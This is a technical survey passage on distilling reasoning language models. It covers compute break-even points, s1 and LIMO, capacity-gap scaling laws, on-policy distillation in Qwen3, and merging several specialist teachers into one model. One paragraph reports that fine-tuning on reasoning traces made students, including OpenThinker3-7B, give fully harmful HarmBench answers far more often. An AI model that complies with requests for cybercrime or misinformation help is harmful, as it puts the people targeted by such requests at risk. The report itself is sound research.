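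OpenThinker3-7B also took a lot of training. In a sample of the data, the traces averaged about 11,600 tokens, which would put the full set at 14 billion tokens. Guha and colleagues trained the model on the full set five times. By the previous section's formula, the student would have to generate about 76 billion tokens in place of QwQ-32B before distillation saved any compute. That figure excludes the 1,000 experiments, which together used 26 times as many examples as the final run if each used 31,600.

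### A thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that ordinary Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 of the remaining examples across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours.

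They also used a trick called budget forcing. When the model tries to stop reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes corrects itself. This improves the score at the price of longer answers. The table compares s1 with other models of the same size, using the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues measured or collected:

| Model | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
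|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | Gemini | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Without budget forcing, s1 improved about half as much as DeepSeek's student on AIME and more than 80% as much on MATH-500, after training on 1/800 as many examples. The AIME figure is unreliable because it comes from a single attempt at each of 30 problems. When Guha and colleagues averaged over repeated attempts, s1 scored 35%, while DeepSeek's much smaller 7B student scored 55%.

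The 1,000 examples also required more teacher output than their number suggests, because Muennighoff and colleagues selected them from 59,000 traces that Gemini wrote. Selecting at random, or only by length or diversity, made the model about 30% worse on AIME on average.

Still, the total compute is small. Suppose a 32B teacher wrote 59 traces of 10,000 tokens for each of 1,000 examples, and a 7B student trained on the chosen traces for seven epochs. The student would break even after generating about 0.8 billion tokens, and over 90% of the one-off compute would go into generating the teacher's traces. A developer who reused somebody else's 1,000 examples would have hardly any compute to recover.

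The choice of teacher made a large difference even when the questions were the same. Guha and colleagues compared versions of s1's data set with answers from different models. A student trained on R1's answers scored 63.6% on GPQA, while one trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scored only 51.5%. Yet Claude itself did slightly better than R1 on GPQA (about 76% against 73.7%). This is better evidence than the QwQ comparison that a model's own score doesn't determine how useful its traces are.

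### New skills or existing ones?

A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics. *LIMO* (2025), which also used a very small data set, therefore proposes that the student already has the knowledge it needs from pre-training and learns from the traces only how to use it in a long chain of thought. If so, a few hundred good examples are enough, provided that pre-training covered the subject well. The alternative is that students learn new methods from the traces.

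The two explanations make different predictions. If students mainly learn new mathematics, then wrong solutions should harm them, problems they can already solve should be useless, and a wider range of problems should help. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three predictions.

Researchers had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions, and trained separate models on each group. Across several base models and five mathematics tests, training on wrong solutions gave 94.7% of the improvement that training on correct ones did. The students also got better at the problems whose wrong solutions they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on these problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct solutions.

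Yu and colleagues then used only problems that the student had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. There were 444 of these for an 8B model and 643 for a 14B one. Training on many solutions to them improved scores about as much as training on 3,000 random problems. The number of different problems also made little difference, since 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked about as well as 16,000 with four each.

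These results strongly favour the existing-knowledge explanation, with some reservations. A solution with a wrong final answer may still consist mostly of sound steps. The traces averaged 1,337 tokens, far fewer than R1's. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to give an answer in the required form, because Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.2% on GPQA before training, which is worse than guessing.

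Results with weaker base models are more mixed. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 100,000 of their examples. On MATH-500, Llama rose from 43.2% to 83.8% and Qwen from 70.6% to 89.0%. On AIME 2024, Llama rose from 4.7% to 37.0% and Qwen from 15.0% to 54.3%. Llama's weaker start held it back, as *LIMO* would predict, but it closed most of the gap with Qwen on MATH-500, the easier test. Either its first score understated its mathematical ability or it learned some mathematics from the traces.

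The student's existing knowledge also can't easily explain why more data keeps helping. In the OpenThoughts experiments, scores on many tests were still rising at around a million examples, though MATH-500 had levelled off. As the previous section described, DeepSeek's 7B student could solve problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it got. Perhaps a student picks up the habit of long reasoning from the first few thousand traces and new methods from the rest. Yu and colleagues worked with tens of thousands of traces at most, so their tests don't rule this out.

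Even the habit of long reasoning isn't entirely something the student already had. In standard fine-tuning, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token. Some researchers recommend using −p instead. The gradients (the directions in which training changes the parameters) are related by

∇(−log p) = (1/p) × ∇(−p)

The standard loss puts far more weight than −p on tokens that the student finds unlikely, 100 times more for a token with a probability of 1%. Yu and colleagues found that −p worked better on simple solutions averaging 426 tokens, where unlikely tokens are mostly noise, but much worse on traces averaging 9,062 tokens. After training on the long traces with −p, Qwen2.5-7B wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 14,000 after standard training. A likely reason is that the student has to learn steps in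 long traces that it would rarely take by itself, such as dropping an approach or deciding to stop.

Guha and colleagues also found that students need long reasoning traces. They removed passages with phrases such as "but wait" from 12,000 traces, which cut the average length from about 11,600 tokens to 328. The student's average score on four tests fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. The edit removed nearly all of the reasoning along with the self-correction, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

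Such examples can also come from the model being trained. *SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rearranged a model's own samples to demonstrate skills such as checking an answer and trying again. Fine-tuning on these samples lowered scores before RL, but after RL the model did better on harder versions of a task.

### When a stronger teacher produces a worse student

If a student must already have much of the knowledge it needs, a small model may be unable to use a strong teacher's output. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied this limit in pre-training by training students to match a teacher's full output probabilities. The experiments used models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens.

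They measured success by cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next in a text. Lower is better. For an ordinary model with N parameters and D training tokens, they use the formula

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest shrinks as the model and its training data grow. The loss of a distilled student with N_S parameters and D_S tokens is

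L_S = L_T + M × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

M = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ × f₁)

L_T is the teacher's loss, and L₀ is the loss the student would have reached with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their experiments. The law matched their results to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data don't appear in it separately, because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

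Under this formula, a better teacher can produce a worse student. As L_T falls, the first term improves but M grows, because a more capable teacher's probabilities are harder for the student to match. For example, if a teacher has a loss of 2.5 and the student ends up 0.2 behind it, the student's loss is 2.7. If a better teacher has a loss of 2.3 but the student ends up 0.5 behind, the student's loss is 2.8.

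This is called the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues find that it depends on how well each model can learn, which L_T and L₀ measure, rather than on a difference in size, as earlier work often described it. A student that trains on more tokens can therefore make use of a better teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation beats ordinary pre-training. The compute for distillation includes running the teacher and training the student. It can also include training the teacher, which takes roughly 6 × N_T × D_T for a teacher with N_T parameters and D_T training tokens. (Their formula is more exact and includes attention.) If the teacher already exists, distillation is more efficient up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that, ordinary training does as well. If a developer has to train the teacher and wants only one student,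 ordinary training is always better. Distillation may still be worthwhile if the teacher is used to train several students or is itself served to users, as R1 was.

The last result doesn't directly apply to reasoning models. An ordinary model can learn from the same web text as the teacher, but the web has no comparable supply of long reasoning traces. A developer without a teacher would have to use RL, which in DeepSeek's test produced a worse 32B model than distillation.

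### Small students and long traces

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found something like the capacity gap with written traces. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. For long traces they used QwQ-32B-Preview, and for short ones Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In a second comparison, a 72B and a 3B Qwen model, neither of them a reasoning model, served as the large and small teachers. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests:

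| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
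| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Long traces were worse for every student up to 3B and better for every student from 7B upwards. This roughly agrees with Boizard and colleagues, who found that reasoning traces justified their extra compute only from 7B. The effect of teacher size is less clear. Li and colleagues conclude that students of up to 3B don't consistently benefit from a larger teacher, but both 3B students did slightly better with one. Differences of less than a point mean little here, since one more correct answer on AIME moves the average by 0.7 points.

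Mixing long and short traces worked best for the 3B students. With one long trace for every four short ones, Qwen2.5-3B reached 45.9%, compared with 40.3% on long traces alone and 43.4% on short ones alone. The mix also takes less teacher compute than long traces alone, because short solutions have fewer tokens.

Li and colleagues suspect that small models struggle because they know too little about the subject. In their tests, training on long traces hurt a 1.5B Qwen model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics less than it hurt the general 1.5B model. This supports *LIMO*'s condition that the student must already have the knowledge.

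The size limit may also depend on the amount of data. Li and colleagues' 3B Qwen student scored 56.2% on a test similar to MATH-500 after training on long traces, while DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored 83.9% on MATH-500 after training on about a hundred times as many examples. DeepSeek's student started from a mathematics-specialised model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of data from that of prior knowledge. But Busbridge's law also implies that more training should narrow the gap.

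### Tasks unlike the training data

Students can improve in subjects that their traces don't cover. Yu and colleagues trained models only on mathematics, then tested them on general knowledge, science and programming. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average rose from 25.7% to 32.2% after training on correct solutions and to 31.3% after training on wrong ones. The gains were uneven. After training on correct solutions, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5.6% to 29.4% on LiveCodeBench but fell from 27.2% to 24.0% on GPQA.

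Guha and colleagues saw similar transfer from code to science. Students trained on two different sets of programming traces, neither of which contained science questions, scored 47.3% and 36.7% on GPQA. When the researchers added the same science data to each set, the gap disappeared and both students scored 52.7%.

On a narrow task, a student can outperform its teacher. Guha and colleagues had R1 classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, five times for each of 2,000 cases, and kept the traces that agreed with the majority answer. A 7B student trained on these traces reached 81.9%, while R1 got 73.9%. The student had no expert labels, but majority voting had probably removed many of R1's mistakes from the training data.

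Guha and colleagues found a weakness using "Alice in Wonderland" problems, simple puzzles that come in several versions with different numbers but the same method of solution. The 32B model trained on the first OpenThoughts set solved two versions almost every time and another almost never. The s1 and LIMO models were similarly inconsistent, while OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much more consistent. Imitation may not be the cause, because QwQ-32B, which was trained with RL as well as imitation, was also erratic. Still, all of these 32B models did much better on average than far larger models without long reasoning.

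Fine-tuning on reasoning traces also made the students less likely to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for help with things such as cybercrime and misinformation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave fully harmful answers 14.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 55.5% for OpenThinker3-7B. Guha and colleagues included no safety examples in OpenThinker3-7B's training data.

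## Qwen3: teaching the student on its own attempts

The students in the last two sections learned by copying text a teacher had written, so they got no practice at continuing from their own mistakes. When Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models, it added a second phase in which the student wrote and the teacher scored every token. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), this on-policy distillation gave better results than RL with about a tenth of the chip time.

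### How mistakes compound

When a student trains on a teacher's finished trace, it predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text, but in use it has to continue from its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose the student multiplies 17 by 24 and writes 388 instead of 408. A strong teacher would rarely make that mistake, so the traces contain few examples of what to do after it, and the student may carry the wrong number through the rest of its answer. *KDRL* (2025) describes exposure bias as especially severe for reasoning models because their answers are so long.

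Length matters more when a student can't recover from its mistakes. Suppose a student needs 100 steps to solve a problem and has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake its teacher wouldn't make. It has a 37% chance of finishing without such a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it can never recover from one, it spends an average of 37 steps in unfamiliar situations. With 200 steps, the chance falls to 13% and the average rises to 114 steps, about three times as many. A student that recovered immediately would average only about one bad step in 100, or two in 200.

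Real students fall somewhere in between. Traces from models like R1 include false starts and corrections, so a student can learn something about recovering from mistakes. But those are the teacher's mistakes, and a small model makes other ones too.

### The method, step by step

On-policy distillation repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a problem, or just the first part of one.
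2. The teacher reads the student's text and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. It doesn't write anything itself.
3. The software gives each token a score, ln(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

If the student gave "388" a probability of 60% and the teacher gave it 3%, the score is ln(0.03/0.60), or −3.0. If both give a token the same probability, its score is zero. Because the student writes new answers after each update, it trains on the mistakes it currently makes.

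*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, describes a student model answering a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero, because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave its largest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, and none to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. The scores therefore measure how closely the student's text matches what the teacher would have written next, not whether a statement is true.

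The idea comes from imitation learning in fields such as robotics, where the learner acts and an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Google's T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. Averaged over the students, the method improved summarization 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did, translation 1.7 times as much and arithmetic reasoning 1.9 times as much.

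### Covering everything or concentrating

To move the student toward the teacher, a developer needs a measure of how far apart their probabilities are. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two versions. With T(x) and S(x) as the teacher's and student's probabilities for token x, they are:

forward KL = Σₓ T(x) × ln(T(x)/S(x))

reverse KL = Σₓ S(x) × ln(S(x)/T(x))

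Both are zero if the student matches the teacher exactly. If it can't, they favour different compromises. Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens, each of which starts a different approach to an algebra problem:

| Model | "factor" | "substitute" | "guess" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Student B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

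For student A, the sums are:

forward KL = 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.38 × ln(0.38/0.30) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.30) = 0.24 + 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.28

reverse KL = 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.60) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.38) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.02) = −0.16 − 0.07 + 0.81 = 0.58

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability. It penalises student B heavily for almost never choosing "substitute", but adds only a small penalty for student A's frequent guessing, because the teacher rarely guesses. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability instead, so student A's guessing dominates the sum. Forward KL therefore pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might do, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the teacher's most likely behaviour.

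Concentrating is safer in a long answer. If a problem involves ten such choices, student A gets through without guessing only 3% of the time, while student B and the teacher each do so 82% of the time.

Fine-tuning on the teacher's traces minimises forward KL, as *KDRL* explains. The token scores from the previous subsection give reverse KL instead. Student A's three tokens score +0.41, +0.24 and −2.71, and their average, weighted by how often the student generates each one, is −0.58. This average is the negative of the reverse KL, so raising it lowers the divergence.

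A developer can choose the divergence independently of whether the teacher or the student writes the text. Agarwal and colleagues tried both forward and reverse KL on text written by the student and found that the best choice depended on the task. *MiniLLM* (2023) argues for reverse KL because forward KL makes a small student assign too much probability to text the teacher is unlikely to write. The drawback of reverse KL is that the student's output is less varied. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) finds that it leaves students overconfident, which could hurt methods such as majority voting that rely on different attempts.

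### More feedback from each attempt

RL also trains on the student's own attempts, but it usually gives each attempt a single score. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer, and averages only 0.08 bits if the student solves 1% of the problems. The teacher's probabilities give a separate score for each token, so a 10,000-token answer gets 10,000 scores. Many will be close to zero because the two models assign the token similar probabilities, but the others show where the answer went wrong.

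To measure how much it helps to teach a student on its own attempts, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in under ten steps. Fewer steps, shorter attempts and smaller batches together cut the compute by an estimated factor of 50 to 100. In another run, the student roughly matched the teacher after 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem.

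These figures compare learning a skill from a teacher with discovering it by trial and error. The teacher still had to go through the 70 steps of RL first.

### Alibaba's comparison

Alibaba trained its large Qwen3 models in four stages, two of which used reinforcement learning. It then used two of these models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 235 billion (22 billion active), as teachers for six smaller ones. The students trained first on text written by the teachers, then through on-policy distillation.

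To test the second phase, Alibaba took an 8B student that had finished the first one and trained it further in two ways, using only mathematics and programming problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 64 attempts in brackets:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
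| Fixed traces | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Fixed traces, then RL | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Fixed traces, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and RL took 17,920, so the claim of a tenth holds for this comparison. The gap is wider per point gained on AIME 2024, at about 93 GPU hours for distillation and 1,420 for RL. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also claims that distillation takes a tenth of the GPU hours of the full four-stage training, but this experiment doesn't test that.

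The GPU hours don't include the first phase or the teacher's training. As with R1, a developer who wanted only the small model would have to add the compute used to train the teacher, but Alibaba spread that compute over six students.

Alibaba concludes from the scores in brackets that distillation expanded the range of problems the student could solve at all, while RL didn't. This would fit the earlier finding about R1's 7B student. But the increases from 90.0% to 93.3% and from 83.3% to 86.7% are one extra problem each, which is weak evidence by itself.

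The released students need much less computation to run than their teachers. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters, scored 80.4% on AIME 2024, while the 235B teacher scored 85.7%. If their answers are equally long, the student uses about 15% as much computation per correct answer as the teacher. For R1's 32B student, the figure was 95%. Most of the difference between these two percentages comes from the number of active parameters rather than the training method, because R1's students used all their parameters for every token.

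### Thinking Machines' replication

Thinking Machines ran a simpler version of the experiment. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from the OpenThoughts data, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company estimated, by extrapolating from its fine-tuning results, that reaching 70% with fixed traces alone would take 2 million prompts.

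| Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher FLOP | Student FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 400,000 prompts | 60% | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Then 1.6 million more prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation used about 30 times less compute than the extra fine-tuning would have, or 9 times less for a developer who doesn't have to generate the traces. These ratios cover only the last ten points. If the first 400,000 prompts are included, on-policy distillation brings the total to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP instead of 6.1 × 10²¹, which is 4.4 times less, or 3.4 times less if the developer doesn't have to generate the traces.

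The FLOP counts assume a 32B teacher. Generating a token with an 8B student instead of that teacher saves 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the whole procedure would break even after about 29 billion generated tokens. Training on fixed traces alone would break even after about 128 billion.

The actual teacher was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the 32B model. So the student learned from a finished model of its own size, which Alibaba had already made by distillation. The experiment supports the claim that on-policy distillation is more efficient than adding more traces. It is weaker evidence about RL, because Thinking Machines took the RL score and GPU hours from Alibaba instead of running its own comparison.

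*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from Nvidia, compares distillation with RL from human feedback from the same starting point. On the harder prompts of ArenaHard, a test of chatbot answers, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RL reached 80.7 in 160 steps. On creative writing the two scored almost the same, at 71.0 and 71.2, but distillation again needed a third of the steps.

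### What the method requires

The method needs the teacher's probabilities, so developers mostly use it with their own models or with openly released ones. The teacher and student usually also have to share a vocabulary, though this requirement is becoming less strict. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists software that can distill between models with different vocabularies.

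The teacher also has to run throughout training. By the rules of thumb used earlier, each token takes 2 × N_T FLOP for the teacher to grade, 2 × N_S for the student to write and 6 × N_S for the student to learn from:

FLOP per token = 2 × N_T + 8 × N_S

With a 32B teacher and an 8B student, each model accounts for half the total, which agrees with Thinking Machines' figures. The teacher takes less than half the time, though, because it grades all the tokens of an answer at once, while the student has to write them one by one. In experiments with teachers and students of equal size, *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) found that writing the attempts took most of each training step.

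Finally, the student has to be good enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful. The teacher can grade only what the student writes, so an approach the student never tries gets no score. This is why Alibaba and Thinking Machines both began with fixed traces, which can teach a student approaches it wouldn't otherwise try.

A stronger teacher can lower a student's scores if it writes very differently from the student. *MOPD* (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B and replaced a mathematics teacher of the same origin with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. The student's score fell from 51.5% to 45.6% on one test and from 65.3% to 51.6% on another. When the student had to match the teacher's probabilities for several likely tokens instead of just the one the student wrote, training collapsed and both scores ended below 1%. This resembles the capacity gap from the previous section, though the mismatch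 here seems to be in style as much as ability.

Fixed traces can still be the better choice. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compared them with on-policy distillation, using a 1.7B student. The two methods did about equally well with teachers of the same size. With 8B teachers, in one setting, fixed traces recovered 99.3% of the teachers' performance on the training tasks, while on-policy distillation recovered 73.3%. But the student lost 14.8 points on other tasks with fixed traces, compared with 3.3 points with on-policy distillation. A developer who needs a model only for the training tasks might reasonably accept the larger loss.

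### Several specialist teachers

By 2026, many developers were using on-policy distillation to combine skills from several models into one, rather than to make models smaller. RL in one field tends to damage skills in others. To avoid this, a developer trains several copies of a model with RL, each in a single field, and then distills them all into one student. For each problem, the copy trained in that field grades the student's answer.

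Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models made this way. It also describes two variants. The makers of GLM-5 used an earlier version of the model as the teacher to restore skills lost in later training. The coding company Cursor gave its model a hint and trained it to behave the same way without it.

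Merging the specialists makes the gains from several expensive RL runs available in one model, so users don't have to choose between specialists or run more than one. It usually doesn't reduce the computation per token, because the specialists tend to be the same size as the student.

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. *Motif 3* (2026) merges seven specialists using only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) argues that this makes training noisy and often unstable, so DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so a 10,000-token answer involves over a billion probabilities per teacher. DeepSeek stores only the values from the teacher's last hidden layer for each token and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

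Using the whole vocabulary may not always be worthwhile. In *MOPD*, matching several likely tokens worked about as well as using only the chosen one, provided the teachers came from the same original model.

Fitting the teachers in memory is also a problem. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialist teachers with 250 billion parameters each. They don't all fit on the chips at once, so the software loads them one at a time from ordinary memory.

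The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives detailed results. The table covers the seven tests for which the best teacher was a separate model (on five others, it was the student's own earlier version):

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
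| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (using tools to help customers) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web for obscure facts) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

On six of the seven tests, the student closed nearly all of the gap with the teacher or slightly surpassed it. On BrowseComp, it closed less than a third of the gap. The merger also lowered its creative writing score by 3.9 points compared with its earlier version.

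### Can the student pass its teacher?

Pure distillation trains a student to match the teacher's probabilities, so a student that matched them exactly would only equal the teacher. A student can still score higher if it differs from the teacher by favoring the right approach more often. In the algebra example, the teacher factors 60% of the time and student B 96%. Although student B learned everything from the teacher, it will solve more problems than the teacher if factoring is the right approach, and far fewer if substituting is.

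A student with several teachers can also outdo each of them overall by combining their strengths, even if it doesn't beat any specialist in its own field. MiMo-V2-Flash beat its specialists on five of the seven tests, but by at most 1.8 points, and Xiaomi by default adds an RL reward for good final answers to the teacher's scores. The results therefore don't show that distillation alone took the student past its teachers.

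Some modified versions of on-policy distillation have produced larger gains. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a 0.6B student beat its 8B teacher's score of 64.5% on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With ordinary on-policy distillation, training collapsed midway and the same student stayed below the teacher. The result covers one narrow kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show that small models can generally overtake large ones.

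RL remains necessary when no teacher has the skill yet. Almost all of the specialists in these projects got their advantage from RL, and Nvidia applied more RL to Nemotron-Cascade 2 after distillation. Thinking Machines suggests that RL uses most of its compute to search for strategies that work, which distillation avoids by copying the final strategy.

That would explain why distillation seems to need so much less compute than RL, and why it can't replace RL. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* proposes alternating the two: each distilled student goes through more RL to produce stronger teachers for the next student.

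## System 2 distillation: getting the same answer with less reasoning

The students in the previous sections save compute mostly by using less of it per token, but they still write thousands of tokens per answer. A developer can also keep a model the same size and train it to write less. This works well for some tasks, but on others, such as arithmetic word problems, a model can lose nearly all the benefit of reasoning once it stops writing out the steps.

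### Training a model on its own conclusions

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is an early and clear version of this idea. The names come from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. For a language model, System 1 means answering directly, and System 2 means any method in which the model writes intermediate text first.

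The teacher and student are the same model, Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions using a System 2 method, usually several times each. The researchers don't need to know the correct answers.
2. The software keeps only consistent results. For most tasks it takes a majority vote. When the model judges which of two texts is better, the software swaps their order and drops the pair if the verdict changes.
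3. The researchers throw away the reasoning and fine-tune the model on the questions and final answers alone.

They tried four System 2 methods. In Rephrase and Respond, the model restates the question before answering it. In System 2 Attention, it first rewrites the question without irrelevant or biased remarks. Branch-Solve-Merge is for judging chatbot answers: the model lists criteria, scores the answers on each one separately and averages the scores. The fourth method is an ordinary chain of thought. The table gives percentages of correct answers (for judging, agreement with human experts), with the average number of tokens written in brackets:

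| Task | Method | Direct | With reasoning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase and Respond | 30.0 (27) | 44.5 (42) | 98.0 (26) |
| Tracking coin flips | Rephrase and Respond | 56.1 (62) | 77.2 (112) | 75.7 (50) |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion | System 2 Attention | 51.6 (165) | 76.0 (147) | 81.3 (56) |
| Judging answers, OASST2 | Branch-Solve-Merge | 32.0 (4) | 49.1 (2,118) | 58.4 (4) |
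| Judging answers, MT-bench | Branch-Solve-Merge | 28.1 (4) | 64.5 (2,063) | 72.4 (4) |
| School word problems, GSM8K | Chain of thought | 7.6 (57) | 52.8 (270) | 7.1 (18) |

Distillation worked on every task except the last, but not all of the gain came from distilled reasoning. On the last-letter task, Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own direct answers, filtered the same way, and it reached 69.5%. More than half of the improvement from 30% to 98% therefore needed no System 2 method. On the coin task, adding "Flip means reverse. Answer the Yes or No question" to the prompt raised the direct score to 66.8% without any training, about half the gain from distillation.

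The judging results are stronger. The distilled model wrote about 1/500 as many tokens as Branch-Solve-Merge and agreed with people more often. It also changed its verdict in only 12% of OASST2 cases when the answers swapped places, compared with 30% for Branch-Solve-Merge, though its training data had been filtered for this kind of consistency.

The real saving is much smaller than 500-fold, because the model still has to process the answers it judges. Yu and colleagues put the compute for Branch-Solve-Merge at five to six times that of an ordinary evaluation. The distilled judge uses about as much compute as one ordinary evaluation, so each use saves the equivalent of four to five. Each of the 19,672 training examples took two Branch-Solve-Merge judgements, or about 39,000 in total. The savings still make up for that compute quickly, after about 47,000 to 49,000 uses, though fine-tuning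 raises the number needed.

Distillation did not improve accuracy on GSM8K. The model trained on 7,461 questions with majority-vote answers, 57% of which were correct, but scored no better than the undistilled model did when answering directly after seeing eight sample questions and answers. Taking a majority vote over ten attempts raised the distilled model's score only to 7.4%, so unlucky sampling doesn't explain the poor result.

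### A compromise in DeepSeek-V3

A developer can remove only some of the reasoning. When DeepSeek fine-tuned V3, it wanted some of R1's accuracy without R1's long answers. An internal R1 model answered accurately but tended to overthink, and its answers were too long and badly formatted.

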